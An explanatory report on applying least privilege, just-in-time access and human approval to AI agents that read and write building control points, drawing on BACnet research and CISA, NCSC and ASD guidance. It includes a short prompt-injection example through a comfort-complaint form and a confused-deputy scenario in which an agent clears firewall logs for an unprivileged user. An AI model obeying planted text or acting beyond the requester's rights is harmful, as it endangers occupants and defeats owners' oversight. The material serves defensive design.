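# Least-privilege and just-in-time authority for AI agents that act on building control systems

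## Building control systems, AI agents and privileged access

A building control system is the sensors, controllers, network and supervisory software that run a building's heating, cooling, ventilation, lighting and related equipment. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), 60% of American commercial buildings above 50,000 square feet (about 4,600 square metres) have one, compared with 13% of smaller ones. Much of the system's work is heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC), which accounts for roughly 38% of the energy that buildings use worldwide (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*).

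Several companies now sell AI agents that connect to these systems. An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are small programs the model can call, for instance to look up a temperature or change a setting. A building owner who buys an agent has to decide what it may look at, what it may change and for how long. These decisions depend a good deal on how the building's existing equipment handles requests, so it helps to follow one reading up to the agent and one command back down.

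### One reading and one command

Suppose a third-floor office is at 24 °C. The electrical resistance of a wall sensor varies with temperature, and a room controller, a small computer nearby, measures that resistance and converts it into a number. The controller stores the number as a point, which is a named value in the building control system. Other points hold the state of a fan, the position of a damper (the flap that regulates air in a duct) or a setpoint, the target value a controller is set to maintain.

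Other devices reach these points through BACnet, a widely used standard protocol for exchanging data and commands between building controllers and software. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, developed it. As Cash, Wang and colleagues explain in *On Automating BACnet Device Discovery and Property Identification*, each device holds a list of objects, and each object has properties such as a name, a unit and a "present value", which is the current reading. A program that wants the temperature sends the controller a "read property" request naming the object and the property, and the controller returns the value. In their laboratory, the program ran on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and the controller was a commercial Siemens room unit with 429 standard objects and 3,025 properties. A whole building has thousands of points, often with cryptic names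 that differ between vendors, as Neubauer and colleagues point out, so finding the right one takes work.

In daily operation, a supervisory server sends most of the requests. It collects values from the controllers, stores their history, raises alarms and draws the screens that operators watch. An agent can take its data from that server or send its own BACnet requests. Either way, it is safer to place a gateway between the agent and the control network, a program that accepts or refuses each request. The gateway fetches the 24 °C value, which reaches the model as text.

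A command follows the same path in the other direction. The model calls a tool to change the third-floor setpoint to 22 °C, the gateway turns the call into a BACnet "write property" request, and the controller replaces the old setpoint with the new one. The controller's own program then compares the measured temperature with the setpoint and adjusts the damper or the cooling valve until the two are close.

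The agent could also skip the setpoint and write directly to the damper's command point. This override would replace the point's normal automatic value until someone or something releases it. Until then, the controller no longer regulates that damper, however warm the room becomes. The toolkit that Cash and colleagues built could move a ventilation damper over the internet.

Many points also follow a schedule, a stored timetable that changes a value at set times, such as lowering the heating at seven every evening. A schedule keeps running after its author has gone home or left the company.

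A controller can acknowledge a command that has no physical effect. In *Security and Human-Centered Assessment of BACnet-Controlled DALI Infrastructure*, Verush (2026) used a test rack in Thun, Switzerland, to trace the lights of one room from the room's object, through two intermediate listings, to a lighting command that drives a group of lamps. Verush then wrote the value 50 to that command. The software reported that the property had changed, although a higher-priority command for 100 was active on the same point. BACnet ranks competing commands by priority, so the lower-priority command has no effect while the other is active.

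### How operational technology differs from office IT

Building control systems are a form of operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) lists building automation as an example of OT, along with industrial control and transport systems. People used to office computing tend to bring assumptions that do not hold for OT.

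The most obvious difference is that mistakes in building control systems have physical effects. An office worker can restore a damaged spreadsheet from yesterday's copy, but an operator who finds that the cooling to a server room has been off all night cannot undo any heat damage by restoring the setpoint.

The equipment is also old. Kroll's *OT Security Lessons from the Trenches* (2025), which draws on the consultancy's assessments of building systems, describes controllers still in use after their makers stopped supporting them, and known flaws that can go unfixed for years. Neubauer and colleagues add that many buildings are decades old, with repeated retrofits and poor documentation. An owner therefore cannot assume that a controller will run new security software, or that anyone has an accurate list of what is connected to it.

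Most of the installations that Kroll describes also have no central logging. In an office system, an administrator can usually find out who changed a file, but in many buildings nobody can determine who changed a setpoint, or even whether the change came from a person, a schedule or a program.

The difference most relevant to AI agents is that the ordinary BACnet protocol lacks authentication, meaning it does not check who is making a request before acting on it. A controller that receives a well-formed "write property" request will generally process it whichever device sent it. In *Breaking BACnet*, Krstic (2025) tested six commercial controllers and found that anyone who could reach the BACnet network could read every sensor, change setpoints for temperature, pressure and flow, and switch physical outputs on and off, and that the changes left no audit trail. In the deployments Krstic tested,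 the company's office network could reach the BACnet network with no firewall rules in between.

Cash and colleagues note that security is optional in the BACnet standard. Because the weakness comes from the standard, there is little reason to think these cases are unusual. The evidence is limited, though, since the sample has only six controllers, and Kroll, which reports the same weakness, gives no counts and sells security assessments. A controller can, however, refuse requests for particular restricted properties, and a newer form of the protocol, BACnet Secure Connect, protects the connection itself, though much installed equipment predates it.

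The Siemens controller that Verush examined offered services to read points, write points, set the clock and restart the device, all over the same connection. Verush notes that support for a service does not guarantee that every such request will take effect. Still, a program that joins such a network to read temperatures can usually send the other requests too. Calling the program "read-only" therefore describes only what its author intended, unless something between the program and the controllers blocks every request except reads.

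### What an AI agent adds

Control systems have operated buildings automatically for decades. A conventional system follows a sequence of operations written by an engineer. For example, if the room is warmer than the setpoint, the system opens a valve, and if the outside air is cold enough, it uses that air for cooling. Even if the sequence is bad, an engineer can read it, test it and predict what it will do at a given temperature, and it stays the same until a person edits it.

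An AI agent chooses its own actions. If someone asks why the third floor feels stuffy, the agent may read twenty points, check the maintenance log, conclude that a damper is sticking and raise the fan speed to compensate. Nobody wrote that sequence of actions in advance, so it hasn't been tested.

An AI agent also reads free text. This is much of its value, since complaints, equipment manuals and work orders hold information that a conventional controller cannot use. But because it reads text, the agent, unlike a thermostat, is vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text placed in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a visitor could type into a comfort-complaint form that the facilities manager has approved 16 °C for the whole floor, and the model might treat the sentence as an order.

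An agent can also act differently on the same request. In *Office-in-the-Loop*, Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) describe seeing this before their trial in a real office in Yokohama. They gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, four imaginary rooms at 19, 23, 25 and 20 °C with a cooling target of 22 °C, and asked how far to open each room's valve. In the answer they print, GPT-4 gave more cooling to the room at 19 °C, already three degrees too cold, than to the room at 23 °C. Only about 30% of the attempts ranked the rooms consistently. Current models are far stronger, and Sawada and colleagues found that later ones tended to give steadier setpoints, so the 30% figure should not be applied to products on sale today, but one good answer to a request is still weak evidence about the next answer to it.

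For the trial, the researchers ran the model ten times for each decision and took the most common answer. They also wrote a permitted range, such as 18 to 26 °C, into the model's instructions, and human operators checked the settings. The written range is the least dependable of these precautions as a limit, because it is only text that the model reads.

Current AI products for buildings differ in how much control they have over equipment. Trane Technologies (2025), a large maker of air-conditioning equipment, announced two such products together. ARIA is a conversational agent for facility staff. According to Trane's *Smarter Building Insights with AI*, it has access to live and historical data and recommends maintenance. AI Control adjusts the HVAC equipment automatically. A buyer who knows only that a building has Trane's AI therefore can't tell whether the AI can operate equipment.

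Noda, a software company, goes further with a single agent. *Noda Launches Agentic AI for Commercial Building Operations* (Russo, 2026) reported the launch in July. Noda says in *Does Agentic AI Work With Your Existing BMS?* that the agent reads trends, alarms, schedules and equipment status across every point the building already collects, and writes corrections back within limits the owner approves. It connects through a small pre-wired device that plugs into the building's control network and can both read and write. Even an owner who starts with read-only access has therefore probably installed hardware that can write, so the restriction has to come from the device's settings.

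Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (October 2026) describes Honeywell's Forge Cognition, which uses agents to sort alarms, spot failing equipment and coordinate actions across connected systems. Customers choose a manual, semi-autonomous or autonomous mode, and operators can override the platform at any time. Honeywell is piloting it at sites that include a hotel in Dubai, a shopping mall in Singapore and Vanderbilt University. Owners may need to ask what each mode allows, since "semi-autonomous" could cover a lighting schedule in one building and a chiller in another.

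These are vendors' descriptions of their own products, and independent evidence is much more limited. Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models in HVAC work, published up to March 2026. Four reached a field pilot, and none reported sustained operation. This does not show that the products fail, because journals publish slowly and some of these products are newer than the review. But an owner has little besides the vendor's claims to rely on when setting the agent's limits, which is a reason to start with narrow ones.

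### Privileged access and the four kinds of authority

Least privilege, an old rule in computer security, means giving a user or program only the access its task requires. It is usually paired with default deny, which Forrester's *You Know Who’s In The Building — But Who’s In Your Network?* states as "If not explicitly allowed, it should be denied." Under these rules, an agent asked to explain a comfort complaint on the third floor would have permission to read that floor's points and the equipment that serves them, but no permission to write anything.

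In a building, privileged access is access that can change the plant, its safety or its configuration. This covers much more than the administrator's account that the term suggests in office IT, because even an ordinary setpoint change alters the plant, and on many networks any connected program can make one.

Privileged access management (PAM) is the set of controls an organisation places on such access: vaulting, approval, time limits and session recording. Vaulting keeps passwords and keys in a protected store so that users and programs do not hold their own copies. With just-in-time access, an organisation grants privileged access only when it is needed and withdraws it after a short, stated period. The alternative, standing access, is common in buildings, where maintenance contractors often keep permanent remote accounts. Kroll recalls the best-known result, in which attackers used an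 HVAC contractor's access to enter the network of the American retailer Target in 2013 and stole millions of payment-card records. An AI agent with a permanent password to the control network would be another standing account, and it would use that access often. In April 2026 five US government bodies published guidance on access in this setting, CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026).

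An agent can have four kinds of authority. Read authority lets it fetch values, histories, alarms and schedules without changing them. Draft authority lets it propose a change but not carry it out. Schedule authority lets it store a command that takes effect later without a further decision. Write authority lets it change a point immediately.

The main distinction is between drafting and scheduling. An agent that reads or drafts leaves the plant unchanged unless a person acts, while one that schedules or writes changes it unless a person or some other safeguard intervenes. A wrong draft can still do harm if it persuades a tired operator, but someone who knows the building at least has a chance to reject it. The arrangement in Yokohama was close to this. The model proposed setpoints every two hours, operators checked them, and the occupants could apply them at the thermostats.

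Scheduling is the kind of action people are most likely to mistake for a proposal, because nothing moves when the agent stores the command. But a command stored at four in the afternoon to shut down ventilation at three in the morning will run when someone is least likely to be watching the building. There is also no reason to expect agents to be better at scheduling than at direct control. In *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents*, He and Jazizadeh (2025) tested a prototype on 120 requests, using energy data from four households and simulated devices. It was right 86% of the time on device control and 74% on scheduling and automation. The test was small and concerned homes, so the exact figures will not transfer to an office tower.

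A feature should be classified by what it does, whatever its label. Some software presents a change for approval but applies it anyway if nobody objects within an hour. This is a scheduled change, so the agent needs authority to schedule changes.

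## What government guidance says about privileged access in operational technology

Between December 2025 and May 2026, cyber security agencies in several countries published four joint guides that affect how an owner should connect an AI agent to a building. None is specifically about buildings. The guide with the most advice on privileged access does not discuss AI agents, and the guide on AI agents was written for office IT, so an owner has to combine the guides' advice.

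The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. CISA wrote the guide with the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guide covers AI, including AI agents, in the operational technology of critical infrastructure, such as dams and wastewater plants.

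Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (UK NCSC, 2026) followed on 15 January with *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology*, which covers any network link into OT. Seven agencies contributed, including CISA and ASD's ACSC.

The third guide, *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, comes only from US agencies. CISA published it on 29 April 2026 with the FBI and the Departments of War, Energy and State. Zero trust is a security approach in which the system keeps checking users' identity and permissions instead of trusting them just because they are on the right network. In this guide, "agent" means a monitoring program installed on a computer.

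ASD's ACSC published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026, with co-authors from American, Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies. The whole document is about AI agents, and it refers readers to the December guide for the governance of AI in OT.

### Privileged access in the April guide

CISA and its co-authors ask security teams to identify every account that could compromise the safety or integrity of the OT environment and treat it as privileged. They count building automation as OT, so an account that can send BACnet writes to a boiler would be privileged even if the contract describes it as a monitoring service.

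Organisations often intend remote access only for monitoring or emergency changes, but according to the guide they cannot enforce that limit without privileged access management (PAM). In a building, ordinary BACnet lacks authentication, so a remote user who is only supposed to read temperatures can also change them.

The statement is slightly too strong. An owner can also enforce read-only access with a data diode, which the same guide lists among its tools. A diode's hardware lets data travel in only one direction. But a BACnet read needs a request to go in, so an agent outside the control network cannot query a controller through a diode that only sends data out. A program inside the network has to read the points and send the values out. The statement holds for any two-way connection, although PAM may still not be enough. If a PAM product controls only who may open a session, a user with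 an open session can send writes as well as reads.

The guide describes several measures that make up or support PAM, including password vaults and session recording. It acknowledges that operators of older equipment often share one account, and it recommends a vault partly because this makes a shared password easier to change regularly. Session recording means logging every privileged session, and the guide recommends sending the logs out of the OT network over a link that nobody can use to get back in.

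Government guidance recommends just-in-time access "where possible without compromising the safety and integrity of the environment". Operators already use it widely to limit a vendor's remote connection to an agreed maintenance window. The guidance also recommends that owners check that access continues to be granted on time, because slow approval can affect safety and encourages staff to set up unofficial workarounds.

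The guidance strongly recommends a jump host, a hardened computer that serves as the only entry point for remote users. It sits in a demilitarised zone (DMZ), a buffer network between the office and OT networks. Because every remote user has to log in there, the jump host adds authentication to an old network that has none of its own. It should require multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone.

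Break-glass accounts provide emergency access, which the guidance calls "non-negotiable". It suggests short-lived, strictly audited accounts backed by written procedures. The UK NCSC adds that any attempt to use such an account should trigger the security team's most serious alarm, and that nobody should use one for routine remote work.

The April guide's most useful provision for a building agent is a single line on "data tag access", which recommends separate read and write permissions for individual data points in controllers. An agent could then read every temperature on a floor but write only to three setpoints. The guide does not explain how to do this on equipment that cannot tell one requester from another, which includes most ordinary BACnet controllers. In practice, a gateway in front of them has to enforce the permissions.

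The UK NCSC describes how such a gateway can use deep packet inspection to examine the content of each message, distinguish read commands from write commands, and block the writes. On an encrypted network, the inspecting device has to decrypt the traffic, so an attacker who takes over that device can read or alter everything that passes through it. Few owners will face this risk soon because, as CISA notes, the secure versions of industrial protocols, including BACnet Secure Connect, are often switched off to make integration simpler or to keep older equipment working.

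### Moving data out and keeping people in control

CISA and its partners prefer that the OT network push data out to AI systems, so that the AI has no lasting connection into the network. They suggest sending only the values or summaries the AI needs, through one-way transfers and a staging area with an audit trail. The UK NCSC describes a similar arrangement for data sharing in general, in which the owner copies the historian (the database that stores past readings) into the DMZ and outside systems query the copy.

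This suits an agent that only reads or drafts. An agent explaining why a meeting room was stuffy on Tuesday needs Tuesday's readings but doesn't need to contact the controller. However, the agent receives only the points somebody chose to export, and only after a short delay.

The UK NCSC also recommends that the OT side start every connection, so that the control network does not have to accept connections from outside. Commands can still come in over the connections it starts. For example, a device in the plant room can open a connection to a vendor's cloud service, and the service can send write commands back over it. The UK NCSC treats one-way traffic as a further measure to adopt where possible. An owner told that a product makes "outbound connections only" should therefore ask whether it can still receive commands.

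CISA and its partners advise owners to limit active control of OT by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and delay and warning that problems can escalate before operators notice. For AI that only makes recommendations, they suggest putting each one through the organisation's existing change-approval process. For AI that acts directly, they suggest having a person step in, triggered by a safety threshold, a second sensor or a change in the state of the plant. In a building, if an independent room sensor falls below 19 °C while an agent is lowering the supply-air temperature, the gateway might suspend the agent and call an operator.

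The guide says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because they can produce false but plausible answers. It also says that every process that uses AI should be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual operation.

ASD's ACSC and its partners go further in May. They advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They call for just-in-time credentials for privileged or high-impact actions, credentials that expire when the agent's job is complete, and a central service that checks permission at each request. They illustrate the need for these checks with an invented scenario in which a customer-support agent relies on permissions checked only at start-up. When an attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent, it goes on using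 account-management functions that should have needed a fresh check. With the same flaw, an agent allowed to cool a conference floor at 8 a.m. might still hold that permission at midnight.

In another scenario, an agent that installs software updates can write to every file on the company's computers. A member of staff outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. Security specialists call this a confused deputy, a trusted program that somebody uses to do what they could not do themselves. A tenant with no access to the building control system could do the same by asking an agent to run the cooling all weekend. Limiting the agent's own permissions does not solve this, because the agent is allowed to change the cooling. The gateway also needs to check who asked and what that person may request.

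Under the May guide, the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need human approval. The guide also bars agents from changing their own privileges.

### NIST SP 800-82 and ISA/IEC 62443

CISA and its co-authors aligned the April guide with two older bodies of work, one of which is NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (SP 800-82). Its latest completed edition is Revision 3, from September 2023. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) opened work on Revision 4 in January. NIST proposed to say more about particular kinds of OT, such as building automation, and about technologies such as AI and zero trust. Anyone citing SP 800-82 should check whether a draft of Revision 4 has appeared since.

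In Revision 3, NIST recommends giving each role only the access that its job requires. It distinguishes viewing, using and altering specific data or device functions, which is close to the distinction building owners need between reading a point and writing to it. It also recommends that access systems verify people, processes and devices before granting access. Where equipment cannot support logins, or where logins would harm safety or performance, NIST allows an equivalent measure, such as a keycard on the control-room door. A locked door restricts people but does not stop a program from connecting over the network, so old controllers that rely on one need a different safeguard before an agent connects.

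ISA/IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems. The first edition of part 3-3, from August 2013, sets requirements for whole systems (IEC, 2013). The second edition of part 2-1 covers the security programme that an owner should run, and permits substitute measures where old equipment lacks the necessary features (IEC, 2024).

"Use control", one of the seven basic requirements in the series, governs what users may do once they have logged in. The Art of Service's *IEC 62443 62443-3-3-FR2-SR-2-1*, an entry on a compliance website, gives the wording of the base rule in part 3-3. A system must be able to enforce the permissions of "all human users", in support of least privilege and separation of duties. An AI agent is not a human user, so a system could meet this rule without limiting an agent.

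The IEC 62443 standards extend permissions to software processes and devices in an optional enhancement. *Fulfillment of the requirements (FR2)*, from the industrial drive maker SEW-Eurodrive, lists this enhancement first among those for individual components. Others cover roles, intervention by a supervisor, and the consent of two people to one action. Consent by two people would naturally suit the approval of an agent's riskier commands, but products may not offer it. In WinCC OA's *IEC 62443 FR*, the compliance table for a supervisory control product, the entries for supervisor override and dual approval both read "Fail". This is only one product, but it shows that a buyer should ask for each enhancement by name, because "compliant with IEC 62443" does not specify which enhancements a product includes. If the supervisory software cannot require a second approval, the gateway or the PAM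 system has to.

### From provision to consequence

| Provision | Source | Consequence for a building agent |
|---|---|---|
| Treat any account that could compromise safety or integrity as privileged | CISA, April 2026 | Bring the agent's account under PAM as soon as it can write to any point |
| Set read and write permissions for each data point | CISA, April 2026 | Keep one list of points the agent may read and a shorter list it may write, and refuse everything else |
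| Send all remote access through a jump host | CISA, April 2026 | Do not let a vendor install its own modem or private link for the agent |
| Grant privileged access only when needed and for a limited time | CISA, April 2026; ASD's ACSC | End write permission with the task, even if the agent goes on reading |
| Push data out of OT | CISA, December 2025 | Let an agent that reads or drafts work from a copy of the data |
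| Give analytics systems no direct control | UK NCSC | Keep the program that writes separate from the agent that analyses |
| Limit active control without a human in the loop | CISA, December 2025 | Have an operator approve changes, or set conditions that return control to one |
| Keep language models away from safety decisions | CISA, December 2025 | Give the agent no authority over functions such as smoke control |
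| Record the AI under an identity of its own | CISA, December 2025 | Never let the agent use an operator's login |
| Enforce permissions for software as well as people | SEW-Eurodrive, listing IEC 62443 | Require this enhancement in the purchase contract |
| Provide break-glass access for emergencies | CISA, April 2026; UK NCSC | Give it to named people and never to the agent |

### Which texts bind anyone

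None of this guidance is binding on most building owners. CISA and its partners state that all action under their December guide is voluntary. The UK NCSC describes its principles as goals "rather than minimum requirements". The April guide makes recommendations, mainly to US government organisations, and the May guide includes a notice that its content is general. NIST wrote SP 800-82 under a law on the security of federal information systems, and organisations outside government may use it voluntarily.

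The clearest exception is the US Department of War's *Zero Trust for Operational Technology*, which carries out a July 2025 directive ordering every part of the department to reach at least a "Target Level" of zero trust, including in OT. The guidance covers control systems in the department's own facilities, along with energy management and life-safety systems. Target Level requires a privileged access management (PAM) system, first for critical uses and then for all uses. It also requires the department's components to block unauthorised access by "non-person entities", a term that would presumably include an AI agent connected to a base's heating. System owners can skip an activity that does not apply if they document the reason, and can manage equipment that does not work with PAM according to its risk.

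The IEC standards bind anyone who accepts them in a contract or is subject to a law that relies on them. In Europe, that law may soon be the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products. CENELEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026) is a draft amendment that aligns the component standard with the Act. The Act's main duties fall on manufacturers, so it should affect what an owner can buy more than how the owner runs an agent.

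An owner can also make the voluntary guidance binding on a supplier by writing it into the contract. In the December guide, CISA and its partners suggest negotiating terms such as disclosure of AI features, control over when those features are active, and notice if the vendor finds that its AI can take inappropriate action. For a private building, this is probably the most effective way to use the guidance.

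### How well the guidance fits a building agent

The guides differ on how much an agent may do alone. In their December guide, CISA and its partners accept that AI will sometimes control equipment directly, and they describe safeguards for this. In the May guide, ASD's ACSC and its partners restrict agents to low-risk tasks, yet they also give detailed advice on approving high-impact actions. The two positions are compatible if agents start with low-risk work and need human approval for anything more. The May guide supports this reading by recommending "graduated autonomy", in which an organisation increases an agent's independence step by step.

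Neither guide settles whether a one-degree setpoint change is low-risk. It probably is in an open-plan office in spring, but probably not in a room that stores vaccines. Both guides also focus largely on critical infrastructure, where a mistake can cut off an essential service. The owner of an ordinary office has a reasonable case for letting an agent make small comfort changes without approval for each one, though the case is much weaker for a hospital or a data centre.

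The UK NCSC is stricter about direct control of OT, which it says monitoring, analytics and business systems should not have. Read literally, this rules out a single agent that studies a building's data and writes the corrections itself, which is how Noda describes its product. An owner can follow the principle by having the agent draft each change and a separate program with a short list of permissions carry it out. ASD's ACSC suggests a similar division between "Reader" and "Actuator" roles.

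The April guide was written with people and vendors in mind. A maintenance contractor logs in a few times a year, works for two hours and leaves, so a timed window with prior approval causes little trouble. An agent that reviews setpoints every fifteen minutes makes 96 decisions a day. If a person has to grant access for each one, the staff will soon either stop reading the requests or issue a year-long grant, which amounts to standing access. A grant for one defined task, with its own points, limits and end time, avoids both outcomes.

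Some of the other measures also have to be adapted for agents. An agent has no phone to receive a login code, so it needs a cryptographic key or certificate, and the person who approves the grant has to complete the second check. A video of the screen is a useful record of a contractor's work, but an agent's work is better recorded as a list of the requests it sent and the replies it received.

CISA also recommends engineering, safety and operational reviews before any change to an OT system, with a full backup before and after each configuration change. Doing all this for every setpoint adjustment would make an agent useless. A sensible adaptation is to fully review the agent's permitted range once, and again whenever somebody wants to widen it.

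The most serious objection to strict access control is that it can cause harm. NIST points out that operators may need a control screen immediately in an emergency, and that typing a password can delay their response. A technician who cannot reach the approval server may be unable to stop a heating coil from freezing and bursting. Expired credentials can also interrupt operations. CISA observes that signing messages is generally safer than encrypting them, because operations can continue after a certificate expires if the messages remain readable. Even the Department of War's binding rules require a break-glass way to return equipment to insecure protocols when a critical mission depends on it.

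This objection applies much more to operators than to agents. An operator locked out during an emergency may be the only person who can prevent the damage, whereas locking out an agent should make little difference as long as the conventional control sequence still runs and people can still take over. An owner can therefore be generous with emergency access for staff and strict with the agent. Because an agent that loses access halfway through a task may leave an override in place, something other than the agent has to be able to release it.

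The proviso about conventional control can also become harder to meet over time. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. If the owner also lets the old control sequences fall out of date, the building will come to depend on the agent, and cutting off the agent's access will become dangerous too. Periodically running the building with the agent switched off would show whether this has happened.

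## Sorting points and commands by the harm they can cause

Before setting any permissions, the owner needs to list every point and command the agent could reach and sort them by the harm each could cause. The list should include everything the network connection allows, even what the supplier says the agent will never use, because ordinary BACnet does not check who is writing.

### Listing the points and commands

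In their April guide, CISA and its co-authors also begin with an inventory. They prefer to build it by passive monitoring, which means listening to messages that already cross the network, because an active scan can knock an old device offline. In *A test environment for evaluating the cybersecurity of building automation*, Marek, Oberli and colleagues (2025) describe a test in Lucerne in which invited security experts attacked 27 BACnet devices from several manufacturers and found that malformed BACnet messages could crash or disable devices. A sound scanning tool does not send malformed messages, but a badly written one might, so it is safer to start by exporting the point list that the supervisory server already holds.

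Language models can help match exported names to standard labels, but Neubauer and colleagues report that accuracy falls on complex equipment and naming schemes, and they advise having a person validate the result. An engineer should check at least every point proposed as writable against the drawings and control sequences, and any point that nobody can identify should stay unwritable.

Some commands, such as restarting a controller or setting its clock, apply to the whole device and do not appear among its points. A wrong clock shifts every schedule the controller runs, even if nobody has edited them.

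### Four tests

The owner can then ask four questions about each point or command. What is the worst physical result it could cause? Can staff undo that result? How quickly would harm occur, compared with how quickly someone would notice? What happens when many small changes combine?

A command to a point can cause much more serious harm than the point's name suggests. Curry International Tuberculosis Center's *Airborne Infection Isolation Rooms (AIIRs)* (2023) explains that a hospital isolation room keeps airborne germs in by extracting more air than it supplies, which keeps its pressure lower than in the spaces around it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Guidelines for Environmental Infection Control in Health-Care Facilities* (2003) puts the required difference at only 2.5 pascals. Because the pressure is relative, an agent could reverse the airflow just by reducing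 the air supply to the corridor outside.

CISA and its co-authors recommend ranking risks by likelihood as well as impact. For an agent's permissions, sorting by impact alone is probably better at first, because nobody yet has good figures for how often an agent will send a bad command to a given building. Almost any point can lead to a disaster if enough else goes wrong, so a workable rule is to judge the worst result that could occur while the building's independent safeguards still work. The sorting then depends on those safeguards, so the agent must not be able to change them.

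Changes to passwords and programs are harder to reverse than changes to most setpoints, which staff can undo in seconds. In 2021 a German engineering firm lost contact with hundreds of light switches, motion detectors and shutter controllers in an office building it had automated. Dark Reading's *Lights Out* (2021) reports that attackers had wiped three-quarters of the building's automation devices and locked them with a digital key that only the attackers held. The devices used KNX, a building automation standard common in Europe. CISA's advisory *KNX Protocol* explains that on many such devices nobody can reset the password without entering the current one. Inside Lighting's *U.S. Issues Cybersecurity Warning for Building Automation Protocol* reported in July 2026 that CISA had confirmed continuing attacks and that no software patch exists. An agent that set such a password by mistake and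 failed to record it would lock the owner out in much the same way.

### How fast harm comes

The speed test compares how long the plant takes to do damage with how long someone takes to notice and fix the problem. In a server room, damage can happen quickly.

Suppose a room holds 100 kW of computer equipment and 300 cubic metres of air. Almost all of the electricity becomes heat. The air weighs about 360 kg, at 1.2 kg per cubic metre, and each kilogram needs about 1 kilojoule to warm by one degree. If the cooling stops and only the air stores the heat, then

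100 kJ per second ÷ 360 kJ per °C ≈ 0.28 °C per second.

At that rate the room warms by 10 °C in about 36 seconds.

In practice the rise soon slows. *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage*, a white paper by Lin, Zhang and VanGilder for the equipment maker Schneider Electric, explains that the heat first warms the air, at a rate that could easily reach 5 °C a minute or more. The servers' metal, the racks and the walls then begin to absorb it. In one simulation of a room with about 280 cubic metres of air, the average temperature rose by 6.3 °C in the first minute and by only 2.6 °C over the next four. The 400 kW load listed for that room is hard to reconcile with its size and its racks of 1 to 6 kW, so the pattern is more useful than the exact figures.

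After a chiller, the machine that cools the water, stops, the cold water already in the pipes can also keep absorbing heat for a while, but only if the pumps and fans keep running. Stopping a chiller therefore leaves more time to respond than stopping the fans in the server room, which comes close to the 36-second case.

A setpoint change can shorten the time operators have to respond to a cooling failure without causing any immediate trouble. Upsite's *Understanding the Relationship between Uptime and IT Intake Temperatures*, a vendor's article, summarises a study by Kishor Khankari in which cabinets with a 2.5 kW load survived a cooling failure for 3 minutes 15 seconds with supply air at 18 °C, but for only 1 minute 15 seconds at 24 °C. An agent that raised the supply temperature by those six degrees to save energy would take two minutes from the operators' response time, and nobody would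 find out until the next failure.

The most likely result is an outage. *Thermal Management in Large Data Centers* (2021) describes how data centres shut down servers or whole racks above a set inlet temperature to prevent permanent damage. Reversing the command does not restore cooling immediately. *The Heat Is On but the CRACs Are Off*, published by Engineered Systems, gives a restart timeline in which full cooling capacity returns only at eight and a half minutes. *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, by the engineering firm Cundall, reports that returning water in Sydney has become hot enough to make chillers difficult to restart.

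The agent cannot reliably catch its own mistake here. Neubauer and colleagues found response times of seconds to minutes per cycle in the systems they reviewed, and an agent that checks the room every fifteen minutes would miss the whole event.

An ordinary office warms far more slowly than the server room. People, lights and computers might give off 20 watts per square metre, against about 1,000 in the server room if its ceiling is three metres high. If the office air alone absorbed that heat, it would still warm by about 20 °C an hour. But the top ten centimetres of a concrete floor can store more than fifty times as much heat as the air above it, so once the heat spreads into the floor, the office warms by closer to a third of a degree an hour. Most real offices will warm at a rate between these two, because carpets and ceiling tiles slow the flow of heat into the concrete. Control designers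 already use this slow drift in temperature. ASHRAE's *Design and Application of Controls* advises shutting down heating or cooling before people leave, timed so that the temperature stays comfortable until they go, while ventilation continues throughout.

The time people take to notice a bad command varies more than the time it takes to cause harm. On a Tuesday morning, someone will complain about a cold office within an hour, but a bad command issued at 7 p.m. on a Friday can run for 60 hours before anyone arrives to notice it.

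### When small changes combine

The fourth test has to be applied to a whole building, so the example from here on is an invented office building. It has ten floors and 400 zone setpoints, where a zone is an area with its own temperature control. Floor 6, the conference floor, has 12 large zones. One air handler, a unit that conditions air and blows it through the ducts, serves floors 5 and 6. The basement has a server room like the one described earlier, and it gets its chilled water from the same central plant as the offices.

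If the agent lowers one cooling setpoint on floor 6 by a degree, the zone's damper opens further to let in more cold air. A damper that reaches a chosen position, such as 90% open, triggers a cooling request to the air handler, and enough requests cause the air handler to supply colder air to every zone it serves (ACHR News, *Approaching Building Controls a Little Differently*).

The usual logic for this is trim and respond, which ASHRAE (2019) sets out in an addendum to its guideline on control sequences. At each time step, the controller trims the central setpoint by a small fixed amount, normally in the direction that saves energy. If the number of requests, R, is greater than a chosen number of ignored requests, I, the controller also moves the setpoint by (R − I) times a fixed response, up to a maximum.

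If the system ignores the first two requests (I = 2), changing one or two zones doesn't affect the air handler. If all 12 zones on floor 6 send requests, ten count, and people on floor 5 start to feel the colder air. An agent, or an engineer testing one, could change a single zone, see no effect elsewhere and wrongly conclude that the zones are independent.

The same mechanism can let changes to office thermostats affect the server room. Trane notes that ASHRAE's guideline also suggests trim and respond for chilled and hot water temperatures in the central plant. Suppose that on a hot afternoon the agent raises the other 388 office setpoints to cut electricity use. Each change looks harmless on its own, but together they stop the offices from sending cooling requests, and the plant lets its chilled water grow warmer. The server room still needs cold water, but it sends only one request, and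 the plant ignores up to two. The upper limit in the plant's settings then determines how warm the water gets.

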